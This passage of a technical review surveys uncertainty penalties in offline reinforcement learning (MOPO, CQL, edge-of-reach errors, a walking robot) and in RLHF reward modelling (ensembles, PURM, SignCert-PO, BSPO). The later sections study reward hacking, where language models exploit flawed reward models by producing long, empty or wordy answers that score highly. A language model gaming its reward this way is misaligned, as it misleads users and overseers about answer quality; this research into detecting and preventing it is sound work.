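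The theorem explains why a good error estimate would make the policy safe, but it assumes that u is never too small, which nobody can check without access to the real environment. MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation that any of its networks predicts, and Kahn and colleagues warned that such predictions don't necessarily rise on unfamiliar inputs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate has no theoretical guarantee. They tune λ because it should be larger if u understates the true error and smaller if u overstates it.

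### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, needs neither a simulator nor an estimate of uncertainty. It adds a term to the ordinary loss that lowers the Q-values of actions missing from the recordings:

extra loss = α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)]

The sum runs over all the actions in the state, and α sets the strength of the term. Suppose the recorded action has a Q-value of 10 and two unrecorded ones have 12 and 8. The expression in brackets is then 2.14, and training can reduce it by lowering the 12 or raising the 10. If the 12 falls to 6, the expression falls to 0.14 and the recorded action has the highest value. The term lowers the value of an unrecorded action whether it is dangerous or merely untried.

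*Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) compares each method at its most cautious. With a very large α, CQL copies the most common recorded action. With a very large λ, an uncertainty penalty outweighs the reward, and the agent seeks only the lowest uncertainty. If the estimate is wrongly low for a dangerous action, no value of λ solves the problem, because a larger λ pushes the agent towards that action and a smaller one leaves it exposed to overestimated rewards.

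Their own method, deep-SPIBB, uses uncertainty to limit how far the policy may depart from the recorded behaviour. For each state, the policy must satisfy

Σ u(s, a) × |new probability of a − recorded probability of a| ≤ ε

Suppose people in the recordings chose equally often between two actions, and ε is 0.2. If u is 0.5 for both, the new policy can shift the split to 70% and 30% at most. If u is 0.1 for both, it can choose freely. If ε is zero, the policy copies the recordings, no matter how bad the uncertainty estimate is. In tests on balancing a pole, a simple catching game and Atari games, deep-SPIBB consistently beat an uncertainty penalty that used the same estimates.

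### Scores on recorded robot data

Most of the evidence comes from D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots. Its best-known part has three robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, that must run or hop forwards. The recordings come from a random policy ("random"), a half-trained policy ("medium"), a policy's whole training history ("mixed") or a combination of half-trained and expert policies ("medium-expert"). As in the UWAC tests, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

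In 2020, MOPO averaged 36.7 over the 12 datasets, compared with 23.5 for the method it extends, which also trains in a learned simulator but has no penalty. MOPO did better on 11 of the 12, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The exception was the medium-expert Hopper data, where MOPO scored 23.7, the method without the penalty scored 56.0, and a network that copied the recordings scored 111.9.

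MOPO did particularly well when the task differed from the recorded one. Yu and colleagues took recordings of HalfCheetah running and rewarded the agent for jumping while it ran. MOPO earned a reward of 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded run. Even with the penalty, the agent could learn behaviour that wasn't in the data.

These scores are now outdated. On a later version of the same 12 datasets, CQL averages 61.6, MOPO averages 70.3, and VIPO, the best method with explicit pessimism, averages 83.6.

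### Which uncertainty, and how large a penalty?

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six uncertainty measures with the simulator's true error in two tests. In the first, they trained a simulator on one set of recordings and tested it on recordings of other policies. In the second, they trained policies without a penalty, picked the five whose returns the simulator overestimated most, and replayed each simulated step in the real physics engine to measure the error.

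The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the true error, where 1 means that both rank the steps in the same order. It omits the ensemble variance, which did about as well as the standard deviation.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
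| Largest gap between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

MOPO's measure did better than Kahn and colleagues' warning suggests, but the ordinary ensemble standard deviation was slightly better in every column. On HalfCheetah, all the good measures became less accurate when the policy had learned to exploit the simulator, which is the situation the penalty is meant to handle.

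The measures detected simulator errors better than they detected unfamiliar states. Lu and colleagues labelled the 10% of steps with the largest errors, and the ensemble standard deviation separated them from the rest with an AUROC of 0.90. For the 10% of steps furthest from the recorded data, its AUROC was 0.79. This may be an advantage, because a state can be far from the data and still be easy to simulate.

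The best penalty size varied widely between datasets. Yu and colleagues tried λ = 1 and λ = 5, with simulated runs of one or five steps. Lu and colleagues used an automatic search, which selected values of λ from 0.21 to 39.08 and runs of 5 to 47 steps, depending on the dataset. Some of the spread in λ arises because the uncertainty measures have different scales. The tuned versions averaged 65.2, compared with 34.2 for MOPO in the same code, and the improvement was statistically significant on 9 of the 12 datasets.

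An agent with no access to the real environment couldn't be tuned this way. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) point out in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that researchers still give offline methods a budget for testing policies in the real environment. Lu and colleagues got a more realistic average of 49.0 when they used one setting for every dataset and let the program adjust λ during training. This version also used 20-step runs and the ensemble standard deviation, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the better uncertainty measure.

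An ensemble may not be necessary. Benechehab and colleagues replaced MOPO's ensemble with a single network that predicts the next state one part at a time, each based on the parts before it. They report better D4RL scores using this network's own predicted variance as the penalty, and they attribute the result to its good calibration.

### A walking robot trained from recordings

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) tested the same kind of penalty on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They trained a simulator, RWM-O, to predict the next sensor reading from the last 32, taken 50 times a second. Five output networks share one recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. The variance of the five predictions is the epistemic uncertainty, and the program subtracts λ times this variance from the reward.

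To test the estimate, Li and colleagues let the simulator run on its own predictions. The error grew as small mistakes accumulated, and the epistemic uncertainty rose closely with it. The aleatoric estimate stayed low, as expected for a robot whose movements are mostly predictable. They show this agreement in a graph of predicted and true movements but do not report a correlation.

They then trained walking policies with different penalties and tested them outside the learned simulator:

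| Penalty λ | In the learned simulator | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | High reward, from exploiting errors | Collisions, or no walking at all |
| 1.0 | Steadily rising reward | Effective walking |
| 2.0 or more | Little exploration | Standing still or making tiny movements |

Doubling or halving the best penalty value made the policy useless. Choosing the penalty by simulator reward would have been misleading, because the policies with the smallest penalties earned high rewards in the simulator but then failed.

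Li and colleagues also compared training with and without the penalty on a robot arm, a humanoid and ANYmal D, all in ordinary physics simulators. On the arm, training without the penalty worked reasonably well when the recordings covered enough situations. On the two walking robots, training without the penalty led to collisions and falls, and the penalized version did best.

For the real robot, Li and colleagues trained a policy on about an hour of recorded walking (180,000 time steps). A video shows the robot walking with this policy, but they report no success rate, number of falls, or comparison on the real robot with a policy trained without the penalty. The recordings came from an expert policy and contained no falls or collisions, so the penalty mainly had to keep the robot close to behaviour that already worked. Even so, they explain in an appendix that real data and the penalty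 were not enough for fully stable training, partly because the recordings didn't show when the feet touched the ground. They suggest adding data from a physics simulator, although the method was meant to work without one.

### The edge-of-reach problem

If the penalty works by protecting the agent from simulator errors, a better simulator should make it less necessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the extreme case by replacing the learned simulator with the benchmark's true physics. A perfect simulator has no uncertainty, so the penalty drops to zero and all methods that use such a penalty become identical. They compared the results with MOBILE's, one of the strongest of these methods. The last column shows their own method, RAVL.

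| Recordings | MOBILE, learned simulator | Any such method, true physics | RAVL, true physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
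| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

On five of the nine datasets, the score fell by more than 80%. Simulator errors can't be the cause, because there weren't any.

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the short simulated runs. Suppose the recordings contain only state A, and each run lasts three steps. A leads to B, B to C and C to D, and no shorter route reaches D. Training updates the values of A, B and C because the agent acts from them. Every run stops before the agent can act from D, so training never corrects D's value, even though the target for C is the reward plus γ times that value.

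Suppose D is worth nothing and the steps leading to it earn no reward, but the network gives D a value of 100. With γ = 0.9, the estimates for C, B and A become 90, 81 and 73. If another route from A is worth 20, the agent still heads for D. Running more simulations doesn't help, because they all end at D too. Since a single network estimates every value, raising the estimate for C can also raise the one for D, so the values can keep growing.

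D is an edge-of-reach state, one that a simulated run can reach on its last step but never earlier. If the recordings also contained D, or a state one step before it, some runs would continue past D and correct its value. The problem therefore depends on how short the runs are and how much of the environment the recordings cover.

A small test supports this explanation. Sims and colleagues trained an agent to move a point around a plane, with perfect physics and runs of 10 steps instead of the full 30. The agent eventually ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When the researchers supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

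They also found signs of the same fault with learned simulators. Without a penalty, estimated values on the benchmark rose above 10 billion. With γ at 0.99, a real value that high would require a reward of about 100 million at every step, but the simulated rewards were below 10 and no higher than the true ones. On one HalfCheetah dataset, for example, the average reward per step was 4.89 in the simulator and 5.01 with the real physics. Exploiting the simulator's errors therefore can't explain such high estimates.

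Sims and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recorded data, where the learned simulator is also uncertain, so a penalty meant for simulator errors happened to address the edge-of-reach problem too. On three datasets, they found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among value networks, which is high at edge-of-reach states. These correlations are consistent with their suggestion, but they are modest enough that the penalty may also have corrected some simulator errors.

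The collapse in the table is unlikely to happen in exactly that form, because an engineer with a perfect simulator would let each run continue to the end. The practical danger is that a simulator gradually improves while the other settings stay the same. Sims and colleagues moved in steps from the learned simulator to the true physics on one Walker2d dataset, and MOPO failed as the accuracy increased.

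RAVL replaces the penalty on the simulator's uncertainty with pessimism about values. It trains several Q-functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest estimate in each target:

target = r + γ × (lowest of the Q-values for the next state and action)

The Q-functions give similar estimates for states that training has corrected and different estimates for edge-of-reach states. If their estimates for D range from −5 to 100, the target for C uses −5, so the agent has no reason to go to D. With learned simulators, RAVL averaged 77.3 over the 12 datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE. RAVL comes close without penalising the simulator's uncertainty, but it still relies on disagreement within an ensemble.

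The objection applies most clearly to D4RL, whose robots are easy to simulate accurately. Sims and colleagues note that other environments may have both faults, and keeping the simulator penalty improved RAVL's results on tasks with camera images. Simulator errors also seem to have been a real problem for the walking robot at ETH Zurich. Its runs lasted 100 steps, and policies trained with a small penalty earned high rewards in the simulator but failed outside it, whereas the simulated rewards on the benchmark had been about right.

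### Longer runs and no penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, build on this analysis but remove the pessimism. They treat each network in the ensemble as one possible version of the real world and train the agent to earn the highest average return across all of them. The agent also has a memory, so in the real world it can narrow down which version it is in as it gathers evidence, which makes the approach Bayesian.

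One example is a choice between two slot machines. In the recorded data, the first pays out half the time, and there is no data on the second. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always plays the first machine, whereas the Bayesian agent tries the second for a while and then commits to the better one.

Suppose the second machine is equally likely to pay out 10% or 90% of the time, and ten plays are enough to tell which. Over 100 plays, the penalized agent stays on the first machine and wins 50 times on average. The Bayesian agent tries the second machine and wins about 90 times if it is good. If it is bad, the agent wins about once in the ten trial plays and 45 times after switching to the first machine, for a total of 46. Its average is therefore 68 wins, and it risks 4 wins for the chance of 40 more. Exploring is worthwhile here because a bad play does little harm and the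 agent can try again, which wouldn't be true if the unknown action could destroy a robot.

Their practical method, NEUBAY, avoids edge-of-reach errors by making the simulated runs much longer. Over a run of H steps, the target for the first step is in effect

target = discounted sum of H simulated rewards + γ^H × estimated value of the last state

With γ at 0.99, an error of 100 in the last state's value adds 95 to the target after 5 steps, 13 after 200 and less than 1 after 500. But the simulator's own errors accumulate over a long run. NEUBAY therefore uses 100 networks and normalizes their internal signals, which keeps the predictions from growing out of control. It also ends a run when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, so it uses uncertainty to stop the simulation rather than to lower the reward.

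On most tasks, a quarter of the runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps. Ni and colleagues then varied the stopping rule and the penalty separately. The table gives average scores on the 12 D4RL datasets.

| Stop when uncertainty exceeds | Score | | Penalty λ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest in the recordings | 80.1 | | 0 | 80.1 |
| 99.9% of recorded steps | 69.6 | | 0.2 | 80.4 |
| 99% of recorded steps | 45.1 | | 1 | 73.1 |
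| 90% of recorded steps | 22.5 | | 5 | 57.4 |

Stopping earlier was disastrous, and the failed agents had greatly overestimated their values. This is good evidence for Sims and colleagues' diagnosis because the learned simulators had no penalty that could hide the fault. When the runs were long enough, a small penalty made almost no difference on average and a large one did harm.

The agent's memory mattered less on these tasks. An agent that saw only the current state averaged 75.8 on the D4RL running tasks, compared with 80.1 for the full version, and did slightly better on a second set of running tasks. Most of NEUBAY's success there seems to come from the long runs, and less from adapting to the real world than the Bayesian argument would predict. Memory was essential on mazes, where removing it cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3 on the four tasks that the full version could sometimes solve.

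NEUBAY set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, but the best pessimistic methods had higher averages on every group of tasks. NEUBAY averaged 80.1 against their 83.6 on the D4RL running tasks, and 28.8 against 64.9 on the six mazes. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment, as their rivals had done.

The results also depended on the dataset. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of poor behaviour, 5 of 7 with mediocre behaviour but reasonably varied situations, and 3 of 15 that covered only a narrow range of situations. One of its failures was on the medium Hopper dataset, where adding an uncertainty penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8.

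## Penalising uncertain rewards when training language models

A language model can exploit errors in a learned reward, much as a robot's policy can exploit errors in a learned simulator. There is no formula for a helpful answer, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to earn high predicted rewards. MOPO subtracted a penalty from the reward where its simulator was uncertain, and researchers have tried the same where the reward model is uncertain. This penalty uses the reward model's uncertainty, whereas self-certainty, the reward that made models collapse, measured the language model's own confidence.

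### Reward models and overoptimisation

To build a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An ordinary reward model outputs only the score, without an estimate of how reliable it is.

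The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A second term penalises drift from the original model:

training reward = r − β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3 points. The average of the logarithm over all answers is the KL divergence between the new model and the original, so developers call this the KL penalty. It keeps the model close to its original answers, but it penalises drift towards better answers as much as drift towards worse ones.

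Overoptimisation happens when further training raises predicted reward but lowers true quality. Asking people to judge quality throughout training would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a "proxy" reward model learns from those labels, and the language model trains on the proxy's scores. Researchers can then compare the proxy's score for any answer with the gold score.

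The proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises and then falls. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence before it declines. In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty slowed the drift from the original model, but it didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that model.

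### Three ways to combine reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) trains several reward models and compares three rules for combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The third rule lowers a response's reward more when its scores vary more across the models.

| | Clear answer | Off-topic answer |
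|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 4.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 0.22 |

One model scores the off-topic answer far too high, which gives it the higher mean. The minimum and variance rules both rank the clear answer higher. The minimum needs no tuning, but a single model's overly low score can make a good answer's reward too low. The variance rule uses every score but requires choosing λ.

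### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who wants the reward to be low and can shift weight towards the reward models with the lowest scores. The adversary pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the original equal ones. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

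effective reward = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

A larger β penalises shifting weight more heavily, so the result approaches the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is close to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

If eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it −1, the mean score is 0.6 and the sample variance is 0.71.

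| β | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

At β = 0.5, the adversary puts 93% of the weight on the two models whose scores differ from the rest, and the variance rule gives a reward that is slightly too high. At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives −2.96, although no model scored the response below −1. The rule fails because the scores form two separate clusters rather than a bell curve.

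Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and a handful of models is too few to estimate the shape of the distribution. With five models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

The formula doesn't prove that pessimism is correct, because a Bayesian derivation, which averages over the possible rewards, gives the same expression with both minus signs removed. Uncertainty then raises the reward, and the response above would get 0.89 at β = 0.5. Hahami and colleagues choose the pessimistic version to stop the language model from exploiting errors. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test which rule works better in training.

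### Averaging or pessimism?

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the reward models in the main tests had 44 million each, and the gold model had 7 billion. In some tests they flipped a quarter of the training labels, because human annotators usually agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

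The first tests used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the program returns the one with the highest reward. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. The plain mean achieved much of this gain, which seems to come largely from averaging out individual errors. Pessimism made a visible difference with noisy labels, where the mean led to overoptimisation but the other two rules didn't.

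In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it completely. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the final quality. Pessimism therefore let the language model move further from its starting point without overoptimising.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β for the adversary as for the KL penalty, though they say the two needn't be equal. With a KL weight of 0.01, this would set λ to 50. The best λ in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests was 0.5, so the theoretical default could be far too large unless the variance estimates are well calibrated.

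### A reward model that reports its own uncertainty

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation as one. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a single network, PURM, that outputs a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. To estimate the probability that one answer is preferred to another, PURM averages the Bradley–Terry probability over all the scores the two answers might have.

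PURM learns σ, the spread of each reward, from ordinary preference data. Suppose it scores the answer people preferred 2 points above the other. With no spread, it gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.88 of being chosen, and adding spread pulls this towards 0.5. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower instead, the probability is 0.12, and adding spread raises it. Training pushes this probability up, so it shrinks σ when the model ranks the two answers correctly and increases σ when it ranks them wrongly.

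Sun and colleagues found that σ alone didn't work well as a penalty. They instead measure how much an answer's score distribution overlaps with those of other recent answers:

overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The training reward is μ minus 10 times the average overlap. Suppose the other answers all have μ = 0 and σ = 1. A new answer with μ = 4 and σ = 1 has an overlap of 0.14 and loses 1.4 points. With σ = 3 the overlap is 0.52 and it loses 5.2 points, so the less certain score gets the larger penalty.

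But an answer with μ = 0 and σ = 1 overlaps completely with the others and loses 10 points, although its score is no less certain than the first answer's. The formula favours answers with unusual scores, so it could make matters worse when PURM confidently overrates a bad answer.

The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen language model. GPT-4o-mini compared the Qwen model's answers with GPT-4o's. Before training, the Qwen model won 14.6% of the comparisons.

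| Reward model | Training steps to best result | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five models, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five models, minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five models, variance rule | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

With the penalty set to zero, PURM did about as well as the ordinary reward model, which suggests that the penalty caused the improvement. Multiplying the original penalty by five prevented stable learning. The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly improved the best result, and two of them did slightly worse than a single model. Sun and colleagues report one result per method, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

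PURM was also better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar material. Its uncertainty was higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, while disagreement within the ensemble was about the same on all of them.

### Making uncertain changes more expensive

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward alone and multiply the KL penalty by the variance of the reward models' scores:

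training reward = r − variance × log(new probability / original probability)

Making an answer twice as likely then carries a penalty of 0.07 points if the variance is 0.1 and 1.39 points if it is 2. The language model can therefore change more where the reward models give similar scores, and it stays closer to its original behaviour where their scores differ.

Banerjee and colleagues trained ten 2-billion-parameter reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models still disagreed widely about individual answers. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with the variance-based penalty and 80 times with a fixed penalty weight of 1. A larger reward model supplied the true reward. With the fixed penalty, 29% of the runs ended up worse than the original model, compared with 5% with the variance-based penalty. The average true reward was 0.34 with the variance-based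 penalty and 0.31 with the fixed one, which isn't a statistically significant difference.

The variance may also have strengthened the penalty overall, keeping the language model closer to its safe starting point. A run with a fixed penalty of the same average strength would have tested this, but all the comparison runs used a weight of 1.

In six further tests with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a large language model supplied a range of plausible scores for each answer. The share of runs that ended up worse than the original model fell in all six, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 48% to 41% in the worst. However, Banerjee and colleagues defined the true reward as the middle of each range, so the tests show that the method copes with random noise but can't show what happens when the whole range is wrong.

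### Checking the direction of each update

In GRPO, the sign of an answer's advantage (its reward relative to its group's average) determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward errors do the most harm when they give an advantage the wrong sign, because training then reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one.

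Their method, SignCert-PO, needs only one reward model. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of internal features by a list of weights to produce the score. SignCert-PO calculates how much those weights would have to change to reverse an answer's advantage:

robustness = |advantage| / distance between the answer's features and the group's average features

adjusted advantage = advantage × (1 − ε / robustness)

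Suppose two answers are both a distance of 2 from the group's average features, and ε is 0.2. An advantage of 1.0 has a robustness of 0.5 and shrinks to 0.6. An advantage of 0.2 has a robustness of 0.1 and becomes −0.2, so training now makes that answer less likely. The program chooses ε so that a fixed share of the answers in each batch have their advantages reversed. This adjustment is a kind of confidence weight, but because the weight can be negative, it can change what the language model ultimately learns.

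Ono and colleagues compared it with an ensemble that used the variance rule and with two other methods, AdvPO and BSPO. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) presents AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from one reward model's internal features and penalises it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents BSPO, which gives the lowest possible value to any word that would be out of place in the reward model's training data.

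The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a gold model preferred the trained model's answer to one written by a person. The first four columns are for summarising online posts and the last two are for following instructions.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
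| GRPO variant | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six tests. Its advantage over the unprotected GRPO variant ranged from 39 points on the smallest model to 1.3 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen summariser, a difference within the variation between runs. On the smaller Qwen summariser, BSPO beat SignCert-PO by 12 points. SignCert-PO helped most when preference data was scarce, which is when reward models are least reliable.

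The ensemble did worse than no protection on all four summarising tests, and on Pythia 1B it left the language model worse than before training. It used three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, but larger ones didn't improve its result on Pythia 1B.

On that model, the GRPO variant's highest gold reward during training was lower than SignCert-PO's final gold reward, so stopping it early wouldn't have matched SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO also did better at KL weights of 0.005 and 0.01, so its gain didn't come only from training less or drifting less. At a weight of 0.001, both methods collapsed, so SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty.

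### When every reward model makes the same mistake

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members give different scores. Suppose a long, empty answer deserves a score of 0, but all five reward models overrate long answers and give it 2. The mean and the minimum are both 2, and the variance is zero, so the variance rule also gives 2. Training then produces more long, empty answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding reward models removes their independent errors, but that if they share a bias, the language model ends up optimising the biased reward.

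In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving used disagreement among an ensemble of reward models to choose which answers people should label next. This worked no better than choosing at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward model's actual errors. They suspected that the models in the ensemble were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

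Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed. They then trained each one into five reward models, again with different seeds. On familiar data, the 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy.

The reward models disagreed much more about answers that one of them had picked as the best of many. Models with the same pretraining as the one that picked the answers also rated them highly, while models with different pretraining rated them significantly lower. When choosing from 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining made different choices more than half the time. The gap remained in the larger models, so a bigger reward model isn't a substitute for a more varied ensemble.

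Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in later training, and both beat single reward models. But pretraining several language models takes a lot of compute, and separate pretraining didn't remove the errors that came from the shared data. Models rewarded for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, and models rewarded for summary quality still wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts. In one example, every member of the ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question.

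### What disagreement can't measure

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each reward model's error into a part that all of them share and a part of its own. With J reward models whose own errors are independent and equally large,

variance of the average score's error = shared variance + own variance / J

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1) / J

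Suppose the errors of four reward models have a shared variance of 1 and an own variance of 0.25. The error variance of their average score is 1.06, and their disagreement is 0.19. If the shared variance is 0 and the own variance is 4, the error variance is 1 and the disagreement is 3. A penalty proportional to disagreement would be 16 times as large in the second case, although the average score is about equally reliable in both.

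Detecting an error shared by every reward model requires evidence beyond their scores, such as human judgements or a program that checks the answer. If every model gives an answer 2, the scores are identical whether the answer deserves 2 or deserves 0 and all the models are overrating it by 2.

In one test with such evidence, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If all pairs of errors were equally correlated, the correlation would be about 0.56, and any number of similar reward models would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent ones.

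Afrin and Shihab also compared the rules on 120 mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five reward models chose among them. Choosing by the mean reward gave a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems. The variance rule and weighting the reward models by their error covariance each gave 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Using all five reward models beat using one by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Few of the solutions were correct, so this test could have missed a modest benefit from pessimism.

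The covariance analysis can show how much error the reward models share, but only if the outside check is accurate. A noisy check makes the shared error look larger than it is. Two checks with unrelated errors would correct this, but the two held-out reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried on open-ended prompts tended to disagree about which answers were better, with a rank correlation of −0.21. On the mathematics problems, their formal guarantee was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of solutions and would have needed about 100,000.

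### Unfamiliar words and a taste for length

BSPO checks whether an answer resembles the reward model's training data, so it can flag an answer even when all the reward models in an ensemble agree. Dai and colleagues found that a proxy reward model agreed with the gold model's preferences 75.9% of the time on answers made up entirely of words that fitted its training data, but only 58.1% of the time on other answers. These unfamiliar answers became more common as training went on. With a 7-billion-parameter language model and reward models of three sizes, BSPO kept improving the gold score, while training with ensembles of four reward models still led to overoptimisation.

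BSPO can't detect a bias that the reward model learned from its own training data, such as a preference for length. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to remove such biases from the reward model itself. Their model calculates each score from a small number of non-negative factors and treats the factors and their weights as uncertain. Training pushes most of these values towards zero, which discourages the model from relying on superficial features.

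On a test in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for Duan and colleagues' model. The sparse factors may explain this difference better than the uncertainty estimates do, since Duan and colleagues don't subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward.

The effect on the trained language models was mixed. Across eight standard benchmarks, the average rose from 67.5% to 75.0% for one Llama model, with most of the gain coming from a single trivia test, and only from 62.1% to 62.3% for another. (The paper prints lower starting averages, which don't match its own individual scores.)

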